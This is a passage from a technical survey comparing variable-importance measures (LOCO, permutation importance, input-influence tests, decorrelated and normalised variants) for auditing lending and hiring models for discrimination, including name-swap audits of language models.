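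The proof uses the identity that links the two kinds of importance through the models' shortfalls. At that speed, both shortfalls become negligible next to sampling error, so the minipatch estimate and Williamson and colleagues' estimate follow the same bell curve around the same target. The last condition excludes zero importance, which is the case where an auditor would most like to use the theorem.

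For minipatch ensembles, the conditions are also in tension. Suppose a share r of the small models includes W and predicts perfectly, while the rest do as well as possible without W. The ensemble's shortfall is then (1 − r)² times W's population importance. This is 4% of that importance when each minipatch has 80% of the inputs and 86% when it has 7%, and more data doesn't reduce it. But the guarantee from Gan and colleagues requires each minipatch to leave out a fixed share of the inputs.

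Zhao and Williamson's simulation used 1,000 cases and a population importance of 0.071, and it shows how much the results depend on the learner. The table gives the average estimate and how often nominal 95% intervals covered the population value.

| Learner | Minipatches: estimate | Minipatches: coverage | Williamson and colleagues: estimate | Williamson and colleagues: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
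| Logistic regression (correct model) | 0.069 | 92% | 0.072 | 88% |
| Linear regression | 0.059 | 58.5% | 0.062 | 90% |
| Random forest | 0.054 | 8% | 0.059 | 57.5% |

The forest in the minipatch columns is the best of the three settings. With the correct model, the two methods nearly agree. With linear regression, the method of Williamson and colleagues still covers the target 90% of the time, but mainly because its intervals are about three times as wide as those from minipatches. With random forests, even their method, which was designed for population importance, misses the target in more than 40% of samples, much as Paillard and colleagues would predict. An auditor with real data doesn't know the true value and so can't tell which row applies.

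The methods agree better on which inputs matter than on how much they matter. In a second simulation, 800 inputs fell into 14 overlapping groups, three of which contained useful inputs. Both methods gave those three groups intervals above zero in all 500 runs and seldom did so for the others, but the scores were about 0.080 with minipatches and 0.053 with the other method. On data from 611 HIV viruses, both ranked the same three groups of genetic features near the top, but their results differed more for single, correlated features.

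### The same number for every lender

Suppose two lenders serve the same population. One uses a model that subtracts points for men, and the other uses a model that doesn't include sex. The population importance of sex is the same for both because it depends on borrowers and their outcomes, not on the lender's model. This makes the measure stable, but it also means the measure can't be used to distinguish the two lenders.

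Population importance can mislead an auditor in either direction. When a lasso drops an informative column, population importance is positive although the deployed model ignores the column. The opposite case, in which the model uses a column with no population importance, is worse for an applicant. Let Y = Z + ε, with sex (W, coded −1 or 1) unrelated to both, and let the deployed model predict Z + 0.5W because somebody set the points by hand years ago. Changing W from −1 to 1 raises the prediction by a full unit, yet the population importance of sex is zero, and a perfect test of conditional independence would find no dependence. The lender would also pass the semi-knockoff test, even though that test runs the deployed model, because both simulated values of W are equally uninformative about Y.

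Williamson and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that measures of a fixed algorithm can make an opaque prediction tool more transparent, whereas their own measure describes how useful an input could be for prediction.

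## The case for changing the input to the deployed model

An auditor could easily distinguish a model that subtracts points for men from one that leaves sex out by entering each applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing the two scores. The argument for this method is that an audit concerns the model that makes the decisions, so the auditor should change the named input and observe what that model does. This takes no retraining and directly tests whether changing the input changes the output.

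*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that comparing a full model with a reduced one doesn't measure how much either relies on the input. This matters most when inputs are correlated, because models with nearly the same accuracy can then work very differently. In the two-input example with β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the best model predicts W + Z and has a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2Z and a model that predicts 2W each have an error of 1.02. Changing a woman's entry to a man's moves the prediction by 2 in the W + Z model, by 0 in the 2Z model and by 4 in the 2W model. An auditor has to run the lender's model to find out which of these it is.

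### Shuffling a column

The oldest method of this kind is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The auditor runs the deployed model on a set of cases and records its average loss, then shuffles the W column, so that each applicant gets the value of a randomly chosen applicant, and runs the model again. The score is the rise in average loss. Fisher and colleagues generalize this to any fixed model. They call it "model reliance" and usually express it as a ratio, where 2 means that shuffling doubles the average loss and 1 means that it makes no difference.

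Suppose the lender has deployed the true model of the two-input example, βW + γZ. If W′ is the borrowed value, the error after shuffling is β(W − W′) + ε. W and W′ are independent and each has variance 1, so shuffling raises the mean squared error by 2β², whatever the correlation ρ between W and Z. With β = 1, the shuffling score is always 2, while the LOCO importance falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. Bladen and colleagues describe shuffling as a measure of predictive sensitivity and LOCO as a measure of model necessity.

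An interval for this score needs some care because the changes in loss from a single shuffle are not independent. The shuffle uses each applicant's value twice, once in its own row and once in someone else's. Fisher and colleagues average over all possible exchanges between two applicants, and show that for a fixed model the resulting estimates are unbiased and approximately normal in large samples. They also give a simpler version, in which the auditor splits the applicants into pairs and swaps the values within each pair. With 1,000 applicants this gives 500 independent pairs, and the usual interval for a mean applies to the pair averages. If β = 1 and the inputs and noise are normally distributed, a typical 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3, whatever the correlation.

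The auditor should use applicants that the lender didn't train the model on. All of them can be used for measurement, because the auditor has no model to train. The method also gives the right answer when the model ignores W, because every change in loss is then exactly zero and the interval contains only zero.

### Watching the output instead of the error

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick assume only that the auditor can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs, so their method doesn't require outcome data. Their example is a moving company that screens applicants by computer, using gender and the ability to lift heavy weights among other inputs. These two inputs are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. The screening program approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random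 one, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The program therefore relies on lifting ability rather than gender, and the company may be able to defend this as a necessity of the job.

Quantitative input influence is the general form of this experiment:

influence of W = quantity of interest with the real inputs − the same quantity with W drawn at random from its overall distribution

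The quantity can be one person's chance of approval, a group's approval rate, or the gap between two groups' rates. The choice matters because individual effects can cancel out. Suppose that switching the recorded sex of 1,000 applicants turns 30 rejections into approvals and 30 approvals into rejections. The approval rate stays the same, although 6% of the decisions depend on sex. Datta and colleagues also have a version that detects this by measuring how often a random draw changes the decision a person received.

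For an attribute with only two values, swapping each person's value for the other is more informative than drawing one at random, because a random draw often gives people their own value back. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority, a random draw changes the entry for only 9.5% of applicants. If switching the entry would alter 30% of a model's decisions, random draws would therefore show an average influence of less than 3%, while a swap would show the full 30%.

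Because the model is fixed and the applicants are drawn independently, the changes in their outputs are also independent, and the auditor can use the ordinary confidence interval for a mean or a proportion. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single applicant whose prediction changes proves that the model uses the column, without any statistical inference. A negative finding is also stronger than with LOCO. If a swap changes none of the decisions for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 0.3% of decisions in that population.

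Measuring changes in the model's output doesn't require repayment records, so the auditor can also include current applicants and people the lender turned down, whom LOCO has to leave out.

### Reliance that does not help prediction

Permutation importance measures errors and quantitative input influence measures outputs. The two can disagree badly when the lender's past records are themselves biased.

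Suppose sex, W, is coded −1 for women and 1 for men and is independent of creditworthiness, Z. The lender trained its model on ratings by loan officers, who favoured men, so the labels were Z + 0.5W + noise. The model learned to predict exactly Z + 0.5W, like the earlier model with hand-set points. A man therefore scores one point more than an equally creditworthy woman. A model retrained without W predicts Z.

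The auditor could score these models against the old ratings or against a fairer outcome, such as actual repayment, which in this example is Z + noise. The table shows the results under squared error.

| Measure | Scored on past labels | Scored on fair outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared output change | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the past labels, W helps the model reproduce the officers' bias, so removing or shuffling it makes the predictions worse. On the fair outcomes, the half point for sex is only an error. The reduced model doesn't make that error, so LOCO is negative. Shuffling replaces one irrelevant half point with another, so the loss stays the same. The output change is 0.5 in both columns because its calculation doesn't use outcomes.

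An identity shows where the measures part ways. If e is the model's original error (outcome minus prediction) and d is the change in its prediction after shuffling, then under squared error

permutation importance = average of d² − 2 × average of (e × d).

The first term is the mean squared output change. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) that this term equals permutation importance when the model predicts perfectly. The two are also equal whenever the model's errors are pure noise, as they are on the past labels here. On the fair outcomes, the errors depend on W, and the second term cancels the first.

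Shuffling W can even reduce the model's error. Suppose women repay better than men, so that the outcome is Z − 0.5W + noise, with noise of variance 1. Shuffling W then lowers the model's mean squared error from 2 to 1.5, a model reliance of 0.75. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio below 1 is hard to interpret and can arise when a model has the direction of a relationship backwards. An auditor who read it as "less than no reliance" would clear a model that favours men even though they have the worse repayment record.

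Error-based tests can miss a model's reliance on an input that doesn't improve its predictions. This is a serious weakness in a discrimination audit, because an input that affects people's scores without improving accuracy is especially hard to justify.

### Altered inputs that never occur

The main objection to all these methods is that they test the model on people who don't exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and its predictions may reveal little about the relationship it learned.

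Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1 and the ninth a coefficient of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, it still ranked the inputs correctly for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it ranked those two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth as well. Larger samples removed this effect at low correlations, but at high correlations some of it remained even with 5,000 cases.

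A smaller simulation shows why this happens in random forests. The outcome was X₁ plus a little noise, and X₂ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. In a plot of the two inputs, the 200 training cases lay along the diagonal, while many of the shuffled cases fell in the empty corners. There, each tree predicted the average outcome from one end of the diagonal or the other. Shuffling X₂ could therefore change a prediction a lot, which made X₂ look important. Neural networks were unstable in the empty corners, where 100 networks trained on similar data disagreed much more than they did near the data.

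The effect can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of inputs to the Boston housing data, a standard set of 506 records. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase was only 0.72. They found a similar problem with SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to a fixed model's predictions. Its explanation of the prediction for one house used altered records for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000, while the average house value was 22.5. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a value outside their range.

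Some of the inflation in forests, however, may reflect how the forest uses its inputs rather than an artefact. The masking that Bladen and colleagues describe for inputs with opposite effects also works in reverse. When two positively correlated inputs both raise the outcome, trees tend to split on them early. Hooker and Mentch also mention these extra splits. If the deployed forest gives such inputs more weight than the true relationship warrants, a high score correctly describes the forest. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input test and found inflated scores only for the forest, while the neural network's scores stayed close to the right values for independent inputs. This suggests that the bias depends a good deal on how the network is trained.

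### Drawing plausible values

The obvious remedy is to replace W only with values that could occur alongside the applicant's other inputs. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of model reliance in which only applicants with the same Z exchange values. Exact matches are rare when Z contains many columns, so analysts usually rely on a model of W. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence*, use this procedure, known as conditional permutation:

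1. Train a model to predict W from Z.
2. Calculate each case's residual, which is W minus its prediction.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions, which gives every case a new value of W.
4. Run the original model on the new values and halve the rise in loss.

Shuffling residuals would give a sex column values between male and female, so the auditor should instead draw a sex from the predicted probabilities. For continuous inputs, Borgonovo and colleagues propose refining the method by converting every column to a bell-shaped scale before shuffling the residuals, then converting back. This keeps the new values within the range of the data.

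In the two-input example, W − W′ now has variance 2(1 − ρ²), because both values share the part that Z predicts. The loss rises by 2β²(1 − ρ²), and half of that increase equals the LOCO importance, so correlation between the inputs distorts the score again. In the ten-input test, the correct score for the first input under this definition falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when its correlation with the second rises from 0 to 0.9, although its coefficient is 1 in both cases.

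A sex column shows why. If an applicant's other inputs imply a 99% chance of being a woman, a random draw from that distribution will nearly always be "woman". The new value differs from the recorded one about 2% of the time, compared with 50% under an ordinary shuffle of equal numbers of men and women. The model rarely receives "man" as her sex, so the auditor learns little about what it would do if it did.

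Conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as LOCO and has some advantages over it. When Paillard and colleagues used both to find which patient characteristics predict who benefits from a treatment, conditional permutation had lower variance and more power, especially in small samples and with neural networks. It requires a model of W, which is often easier to learn than the outcome, and it reuses the main model instead of training a second one. But it has the same problem as LOCO at zero importance, for which *Semi-knockoffs* mentions a wider interval and a rank test as remedies.

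Like the semi-knockoff test, conditional permutation misses reliance on a column that adds no information about the outcome once Z is known. An auditor who draws plausible values for the column can detect such reliance by measuring the change in the model's output instead of the change in its loss.

### Why an auditor may want the implausible cases

Hooker and Mentch want to learn how inputs relate to outcomes, so a model's behaviour far from the data is a nuisance to them. An auditor, however, may need that behaviour to find out which inputs the model uses. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, imagine a population in which young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. Three credit models make almost identical decisions for this population, but one uses only income, one uses only age, and one uses both. Using income may be lawful even if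 it disadvantages an age group, whereas using age directly may not be. Typical applicants can't show which model the lender has, so the auditor has to test unusual ones, such as a young person with a high income.

Sen and colleagues also prove that accuracy on ordinary cases does little to constrain how a model behaves on other cases. Suppose unusual records make up 2% of real applicants, but redrawing W at random changes the records of 40% of applicants from ordinary to unusual. Then for any model, even one that ignores W, there is a second model that makes the same decision for at least 98% of applicants but changes its decision at least 20% of the time when W is redrawn.

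This theorem supports both sides. It confirms that a model's response to altered inputs may be an accident of training that no data corrected. But the deployed model still has that response and will apply it to any applicant who doesn't fit the usual pattern. A large output change on implausible records shows that the model depends on the column, but not that the lender has treated many real applicants differently because of it.

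An auditor can separate these two findings by estimating how plausible each altered record is and reporting the output changes for plausible and implausible records separately. Hooker and Mentch similarly mark the range of values that the data support in their plots of individual predictions. In many credit files the problem will be mild, because most combinations of income, debt and payment history occur among both men and women. It becomes serious when the other columns together nearly determine the protected attribute, which also causes problems for the corrected versions of LOCO.

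### Swapping names in prompts to language models

For large language models, changing the input is often the only practical option. An outside auditor can't retrain the model, and there is no column to delete because information about sex and race is spread throughout the text. Researchers borrow a method from field experiments on discrimination and submit applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

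Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call candidates for a phone screen. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They used McNemar's test to compare the answers. Because each posting had four pairs, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings.

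The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of those differences are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The gap is smaller than the number of changed decisions because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. In 953 of them it chose only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. Some of these changes may not reflect race, because two White names might also have produced different answers. An auditor could measure how often this happens by swapping names within a racial group.

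Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such a check in their tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

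A lack of significance does not prove fairness, so before running additional tests they set a margin based on the largest ranking penalty in an earlier study, 0.067 places, and checked whether their data could rule it out. The hiring data could, since they limited any penalty to at most 0.052 places. The lending and triage data could not, with limits of 0.132 and 0.232 places. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero.

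The two studies are hard to compare directly. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in the study by Gao and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled their five models, used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and worded their prompts differently. A name is also an imperfect stand-in for race, since it can suggest social class.

Changing a name usually produces a believable application, so extrapolation is less of a worry here than with shuffled columns, but the test as a whole can still look artificial. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four applications that differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time, as they did when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. Such ties don't show how a model would rank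 real candidates, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on groups of applications that also varied in quality. Only 2% of the answers about those groups described a fairness test.

Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in the rankings, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. An auditor who always listed the White name first could easily mistake the effect of order for an effect of race.

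## The case for removing the correlation from the measure

In the two-input example, the LOCO importance of W is β²(1 − ρ²). The factor β² reflects how strongly the outcome depends on W, and 1 − ρ² reflects how much of W the other input leaves unexplained. Several researchers have tried to remove the second factor so that good proxies for W no longer lower W's score.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms for such a score:

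- Functional dependence: the score is zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on W.
- Freedom from correlation: the score may depend on how W is distributed and on how the other inputs are distributed, but not on the relation between them.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the score is β².

Ordinary LOCO fails the second and third axioms, and Shapley values fail all three. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the third axiom is debatable and say their main conclusions don't depend on it.

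### Dividing by what the other inputs cannot predict

The simplest repair is to divide:

normalised LOCO = LOCO importance / average squared error of the best prediction of W from Z

In the two-input example, this is β²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) = β². The result is also β² if the other inputs have curved effects, as long as W's effect is linear with the same slope for everyone. The auditor needs one extra model to predict W from Z.

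The interval also becomes harder to misread, because it widens as the data become less informative, whereas the ordinary interval narrows around a value near zero. With β = 1, 1,000 held-out cases and a denominator the auditor knows, the rescaled interval runs from about 0.85 to 1.15 at ρ = 0 and from about 0.1 to 1.9 at ρ = 0.99. But a test of zero importance gains no power, because the division rescales the estimate and its standard error equally, so at ρ = 0.99 the auditor still needs about 1,255 cases.

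At ρ = 1 the formula gives 0/0. Verdinelli and Wasserman list the value as β², which is the limit as ρ approaches 1, but no data can separate the effects of two identical columns. The division also makes the score depend on units. For example, recoding sex from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1 multiplies the score by four.

When a column has only two values, such as sex, normalised LOCO is exactly a weighted average of b(Z)², where b(Z) is half the difference between the best predictions for a man and a woman with the same other inputs Z. The weights are p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person with those inputs is a man.

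These weights can change the score a great deal. Suppose half of all applicants work in mixed occupations, where p is 50%, and the other half in occupations where 99% of workers have the same sex. If b is 1 in the mixed occupations and 0 in the segregated ones, normalised LOCO is 0.96. If those values are swapped, it is 0.04, although sex matters for half of the applicants in both cases. The measure mostly reflects the effect of sex among people whose sex is hard to guess from their other inputs.

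### Treating W as independent of the other inputs

The measure that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed in 2021, decorrelated LOCO, removes these weights. It is the value LOCO would take if W were independent of Z and nothing else changed:

decorrelated LOCO = average of (μ(W′, Z) − μ₀(Z))² / variance of W

Here μ is the best prediction from all the inputs, W′ is a value of W drawn without regard to Z, and μ₀(Z) is the average of μ(W′, Z) over those draws. The 2021 version leaves out the division. In the two-input example, the difference in brackets is βW′, so the score is β² at every correlation below 1. For a sex column, the score is the unweighted average of b(Z)², which is 0.5 in both versions of the occupation example.

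The estimate takes four steps:

1. Train a model of the outcome on one part of the data.
2. Combine each held-out applicant's W with every other held-out applicant's Z, and let the model predict the outcome for each combination.
3. For each Z, subtract the average prediction over all values of W.
4. Average the squared differences and divide by the variance of W.

### What the correction costs

Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain", because it introduces other kinds of bias.

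The decorrelated score can depend on sparse regions of the data. In the occupation example, about 500 of 1,000 applicants would be in segregated occupations, and only about five of those would belong to the minority sex. Half of the score depends on what the model learned from those five people. With continuous inputs, there may be no similar cases, so the model has to extrapolate, as it does when columns are shuffled. Ordinary and normalised LOCO avoid this because they average only over combinations of inputs that occur.

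The other kind is first-order bias, meaning that the error in the score is proportional to the model's error instead of its square. Suppose W and Z are uncorrelated, β is 1, and the trained model has learned a coefficient of 0.9. LOCO compares losses, so it is 0.99 if the reduced model is perfect, while decorrelated LOCO is 0.9², or 0.81. The error of flexible learners usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so as the data grow, this bias becomes large compared with the width of the interval.

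A correction for first-order bias exists, but it multiplies each case's prediction error by the ratio of how common the case's combination of W and Z would be under independence to how common it really is. If W and Z are balanced yes-or-no inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the ratio is about 0.5 for the 99.5% of cases where they agree and 100 for the rest, so a few cases dominate the correction. With continuous inputs, the auditor must also estimate the ratio.

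In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the corrected version on four simulated settings with 10,000 cases each, using linear models, additive models and random forests. The intervals contained the true value in 0% to 88% of runs, depending on the setting and learner. Coverage improved when they assumed that W's effect follows a curve of a chosen form, whose strength can vary with the other inputs. It was then at least 85% in ten of the twelve combinations of setting and learner, but 0% and 30% in the other two. The assumption extends what the model learned elsewhere to the sparse regions, where an auditor has little data to check it.

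For the uncorrected version, Verdinelli and Wasserman settle for a "variability interval", which covers the average estimate instead of the true value. For a 90% interval, they split the data into five blocks, calculate an estimate in each, and slightly widen the range between the smallest and largest estimates. If each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below its median, all five fall on the same side only one time in 16. But if the typical estimate is 0.81 and the true value is 1, the interval is centred near 0.81 instead of 1.

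Both kinds of bias arise because the auditor has to estimate the best predictor. If the auditor uses the deployed model instead, the predictions in sparse regions are that model's outputs, and only ordinary sampling error remains. For a sex column coded −1 and 1, the formula then gives a quarter of the average squared change in output when the auditor switches each applicant's recorded sex. This is a sound measure of what the deployed model does, but it no longer measures anything about the population or lost accuracy.

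### Four simulated examples

Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the measures on four kinds of data, with 1,000 cases in each, and averaged the results over 100 simulations. They used their modified forests, which fit a linear regression first.

The first example was linear, with Y = 5W + ε and one other input correlated with W. The second was Y = 5cos(W) + 5cos(Z₁) + ε, with the same correlation between W and Z₁. In the third, the outcome depended on the product of a pair of correlated inputs, and the sign of another input determined which pair. Decorrelated LOCO was the least affected by correlation, and normalised LOCO usually did better than the Shapley value.

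The exact values for the cosine example show that normalising can overcorrect. At ρ = 0, the ordinary, decorrelated and normalised importances of W are all 5.0. At ρ = 0.9, the ordinary value falls to 1.8 and the normalised value rises to 9.5, while the decorrelated value stays at 5.0. When Z₁ confines W to a narrow range, normalised LOCO measures how steep the curve is within that range rather than how much the curve varies over all values of W.

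Decorrelated LOCO gave estimates well below the true value of 25 in the fourth example, where Y = 5W + ε and Z₁ = 3W² plus noise. A case with W = 2 has a Z₁ of about 12. Treating the two as independent also combines W = 2 with values such as Z₁ = 0, which almost never occurs in the data, so the model has to extrapolate. Ordinary LOCO does not have this problem here.

### Removing W together with its correlates

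The growing-groups method described earlier keeps the original LOCO score but removes W together with its correlates, adding one more correlate to the group at each step. Verdinelli and Wasserman plot the group's importance against its size.

They tried this with ten inputs, three of which had correlations of 0.95 with each other. The outcome was 2W²Z₁² plus noise, so two of the three mattered. The group's ordinary importance started low and rose as the correlated inputs joined it. Normalised LOCO was less distorted, but it could fall as the group grew, which makes the plot harder to interpret. The order in which inputs join is also partly arbitrary, because the useful Z₁ and the useless third input are equally correlated with W.

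The two-input example shows why a group score doesn't reveal W's share. The importance of W and Z together is β² + γ² + 2βγρ. This equals 1 if W has all the effect (β = 1, γ = 0) and also if it has none (β = 0, γ = 1). If the two effects oppose each other (β = 1, γ = −1) and ρ = 0.95, the group score is only 0.1, although each effect has a magnitude of 1.

An auditor could instead delete the correlated inputs from both models and measure the importance of W. But W's measured importance would then include the effects of the deleted inputs. With β = 0, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.95, it would rise from 0 to 0.90. Verdinelli and Wasserman tried this in 2021, deleting inputs whose correlation with W was above 0.5. In seven of their twelve combinations of setting and learner, the intervals never contained the true decorrelated importance.

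Deleting inputs would work if those left were independent of W and, together with W, predicted as well as the full set. Such a subset seldom exists, so Verdinelli and Wasserman sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to subsets that come close to meeting both conditions. In two examples it was closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO was, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

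### Sharing the credit through hidden inputs

Disentangled feature importance, the method that Du and colleagues propose, also removes the correlation before measuring importance. They transform the inputs into the same number of hidden inputs that are independent of each other, and calculate the importance of each hidden input. They then pass it back to the observed inputs:

score of W = sum over hidden inputs of (importance of the hidden input × squared sensitivity of W to it)

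With two normally distributed inputs and the standard transformation for that case, the score equals W's Shapley value, so an input with no effect of its own again gets credit for being correlated with a useful one.

Du and colleagues included this score in the simulation described earlier, where one input had a coefficient of 5 and a correlated input had no effect. The table gives the exact values at two levels of correlation between these inputs.

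| Measure | Useful input, ρ = 0.2 | Useful input, ρ = 0.8 | Other input, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Normalised LOCO | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 24.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Disentangled importance | 24.5 | 17 | 8 |

In the simulation, which used random forests, every method identified the useful input at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.8, that input's decorrelated and disentangled scores stayed at 16 or more, as did its Shapley value, and the other input's disentangled score was also clearly above zero. Normalised LOCO fell along with ordinary LOCO, even though its exact value doesn't depend on the correlation, probably because the forests are biased when inputs are correlated. An auditor who normalises a LOCO score from an ordinary forest may therefore not get the intended correction.

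Disentangled importance also depends on how the analyst constructs the hidden inputs. For two exact copies, Du and colleagues use one hidden input equal to both and another of pure noise. Each copy then scores (β + γ)². With the transformation for normal inputs, each input's score approaches half of that as ρ approaches 1. They recommend reporting the chosen settings and checking how sensitive the ranking is to them.

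Du and colleagues say their method can be used for auditing and for diagnosing proxy behaviour, but warn that a high score doesn't make an input indispensable. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the input. If the lender's model used only income, and income was correlated with sex, sex could still get a high score.

### Giving unusual cases more weight

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, change how the model is trained instead of how importance is scored. They weight each case by the overall probability of its W value divided by the probability of that value given its other inputs. Cases whose other inputs make their W value less likely therefore count for more, and W is independent of the other inputs in the weighted data. Verdinelli and Wasserman had outlined a version of LOCO with the same weights in 2021.

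One example in the 2025 paper has two yes-or-no inputs that agree in 80% of cases. The outcome equals the first input, and the second has no effect. But the average outcome is 0.8 when the second input is "yes" and 0.2 when it is "no", so the second input looks important. The method weights cases where the inputs agree by 0.625 and cases where they disagree by 2.5. This makes all four combinations equally common, and the average outcome becomes 0.5 for both values of the second input.

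Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). In this example, 1,000 cases count as 640. For any two balanced yes-or-no inputs, the effective sample size is exactly 1 − ρ² times the actual one, and the same factor shrinks the LOCO score. When ρ = 0.99, a sample of 1,000 cases counts as only about 20.

Fröhlich and colleagues therefore cap the largest weights to preserve a minimum effective sample size, although this leaves some correlation in place. In their random forests, the minimum was 25%, and the algorithm recalculated the weights for each candidate input at every split.

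They tested the forests on data with 100 inputs. In one setting, two useful inputs had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with the same useless input. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means every useful input ranks above every useless one. With 5,000 cases and discrete inputs that took only a few values, the ordinary forest scored 0.417, which is the score when the useless input ranks first and the two useful ones follow. The weighted forest scored 0.999. It scored 0.656 when the inputs were continuous, and it did no better than the ordinary forest when there were only 500 cases with discrete inputs. In all of these tests, the weighted forest predicted new data from the same distribution about as accurately as the ordinary forest.

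These results are for ranking inputs and don't include intervals. The weighting also produces a new model, so unless the lender trained its own model this way, the scores apply to a forest that the lender doesn't use for lending decisions.

### Whether importance should be free of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice. They accept that correlation can still raise or lower its value when the relation isn't linear, and they advise reading its intervals as variability intervals.

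Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, question whether freedom from correlation should be an axiom. In their example of predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, so someone interested in what each adds would want both to score lower. The neighbourhood may add information that neither contains, so it could deserve a higher score. For other purposes, such as finding every useful predictor, lowering the scores of correlated inputs would be unwelcome. Like Du and colleagues, they conclude that the right treatment of correlation depends on the purpose.

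They propose a single minimal axiom in place of Verdinelli and Wasserman's three: the score should be zero exactly when W adds no information about the outcome given the other inputs. They show that this axiom agrees with the functional-dependence axiom when the outcome is a function of the inputs plus independent noise, and under a similar condition for yes-or-no outcomes. They also assume that no input is an exact function of the others, which rules out identical columns.

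Under these conditions, ordinary, normalised and decorrelated LOCO all satisfy the minimal axiom, so they identify the same inputs as important and differ only in how much importance they assign. Shapley values don't satisfy it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also reject disentangled importance, because it can assign importance to irrelevant inputs and so lead to many false discoveries.

The minimal axiom suits an auditor who wants to know whether sex adds information, but it doesn't determine how large an effect to report. At ρ = 0.99 and β = 1, ordinary LOCO gives 0.02 and the two corrected versions give 1, yet all three satisfy the axiom. The 0.02 is the accuracy the lender would lose by dropping the sex column, and the 1 is the squared effect of sex on the best prediction when the other inputs stay fixed.

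## The case for auditing proxies and outcomes

A lender can stop its model from using the sex column by deleting the column and retraining, but this may change little for applicants, as the two-input example shows. If β = γ, the covariance of the full model's score with W, which here is the average of their product, is β(1 + ρ). As before, the model retrained without W puts a weight of β(1 + ρ) on Z, so its score's covariance with W is ρβ(1 + ρ). This is a share ρ of the original covariance, or 90% when ρ = 0.9.

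If W is sex, coded as before, the gap between the sexes' average scores is twice this covariance. If β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, deleting the column and retraining narrows the gap from 3.8 points to 3.42. Setting W's weight to zero without retraining narrows it to 1.8, so retraining restores most of the gap that zeroing the weight removes.

A model retrained without the named input passes every test of whether it uses that input. Switching an applicant's recorded sex can't change the output of a model that never receives it, and an auditor has no column left to shuffle or remove. Researchers who want audits to cover proxies and outcomes argue that tests of one named column therefore miss most of what matters. The classic case is redlining. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes lenders who explicitly excluded race but used zip codes, which are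 strongly linked to race in segregated areas.

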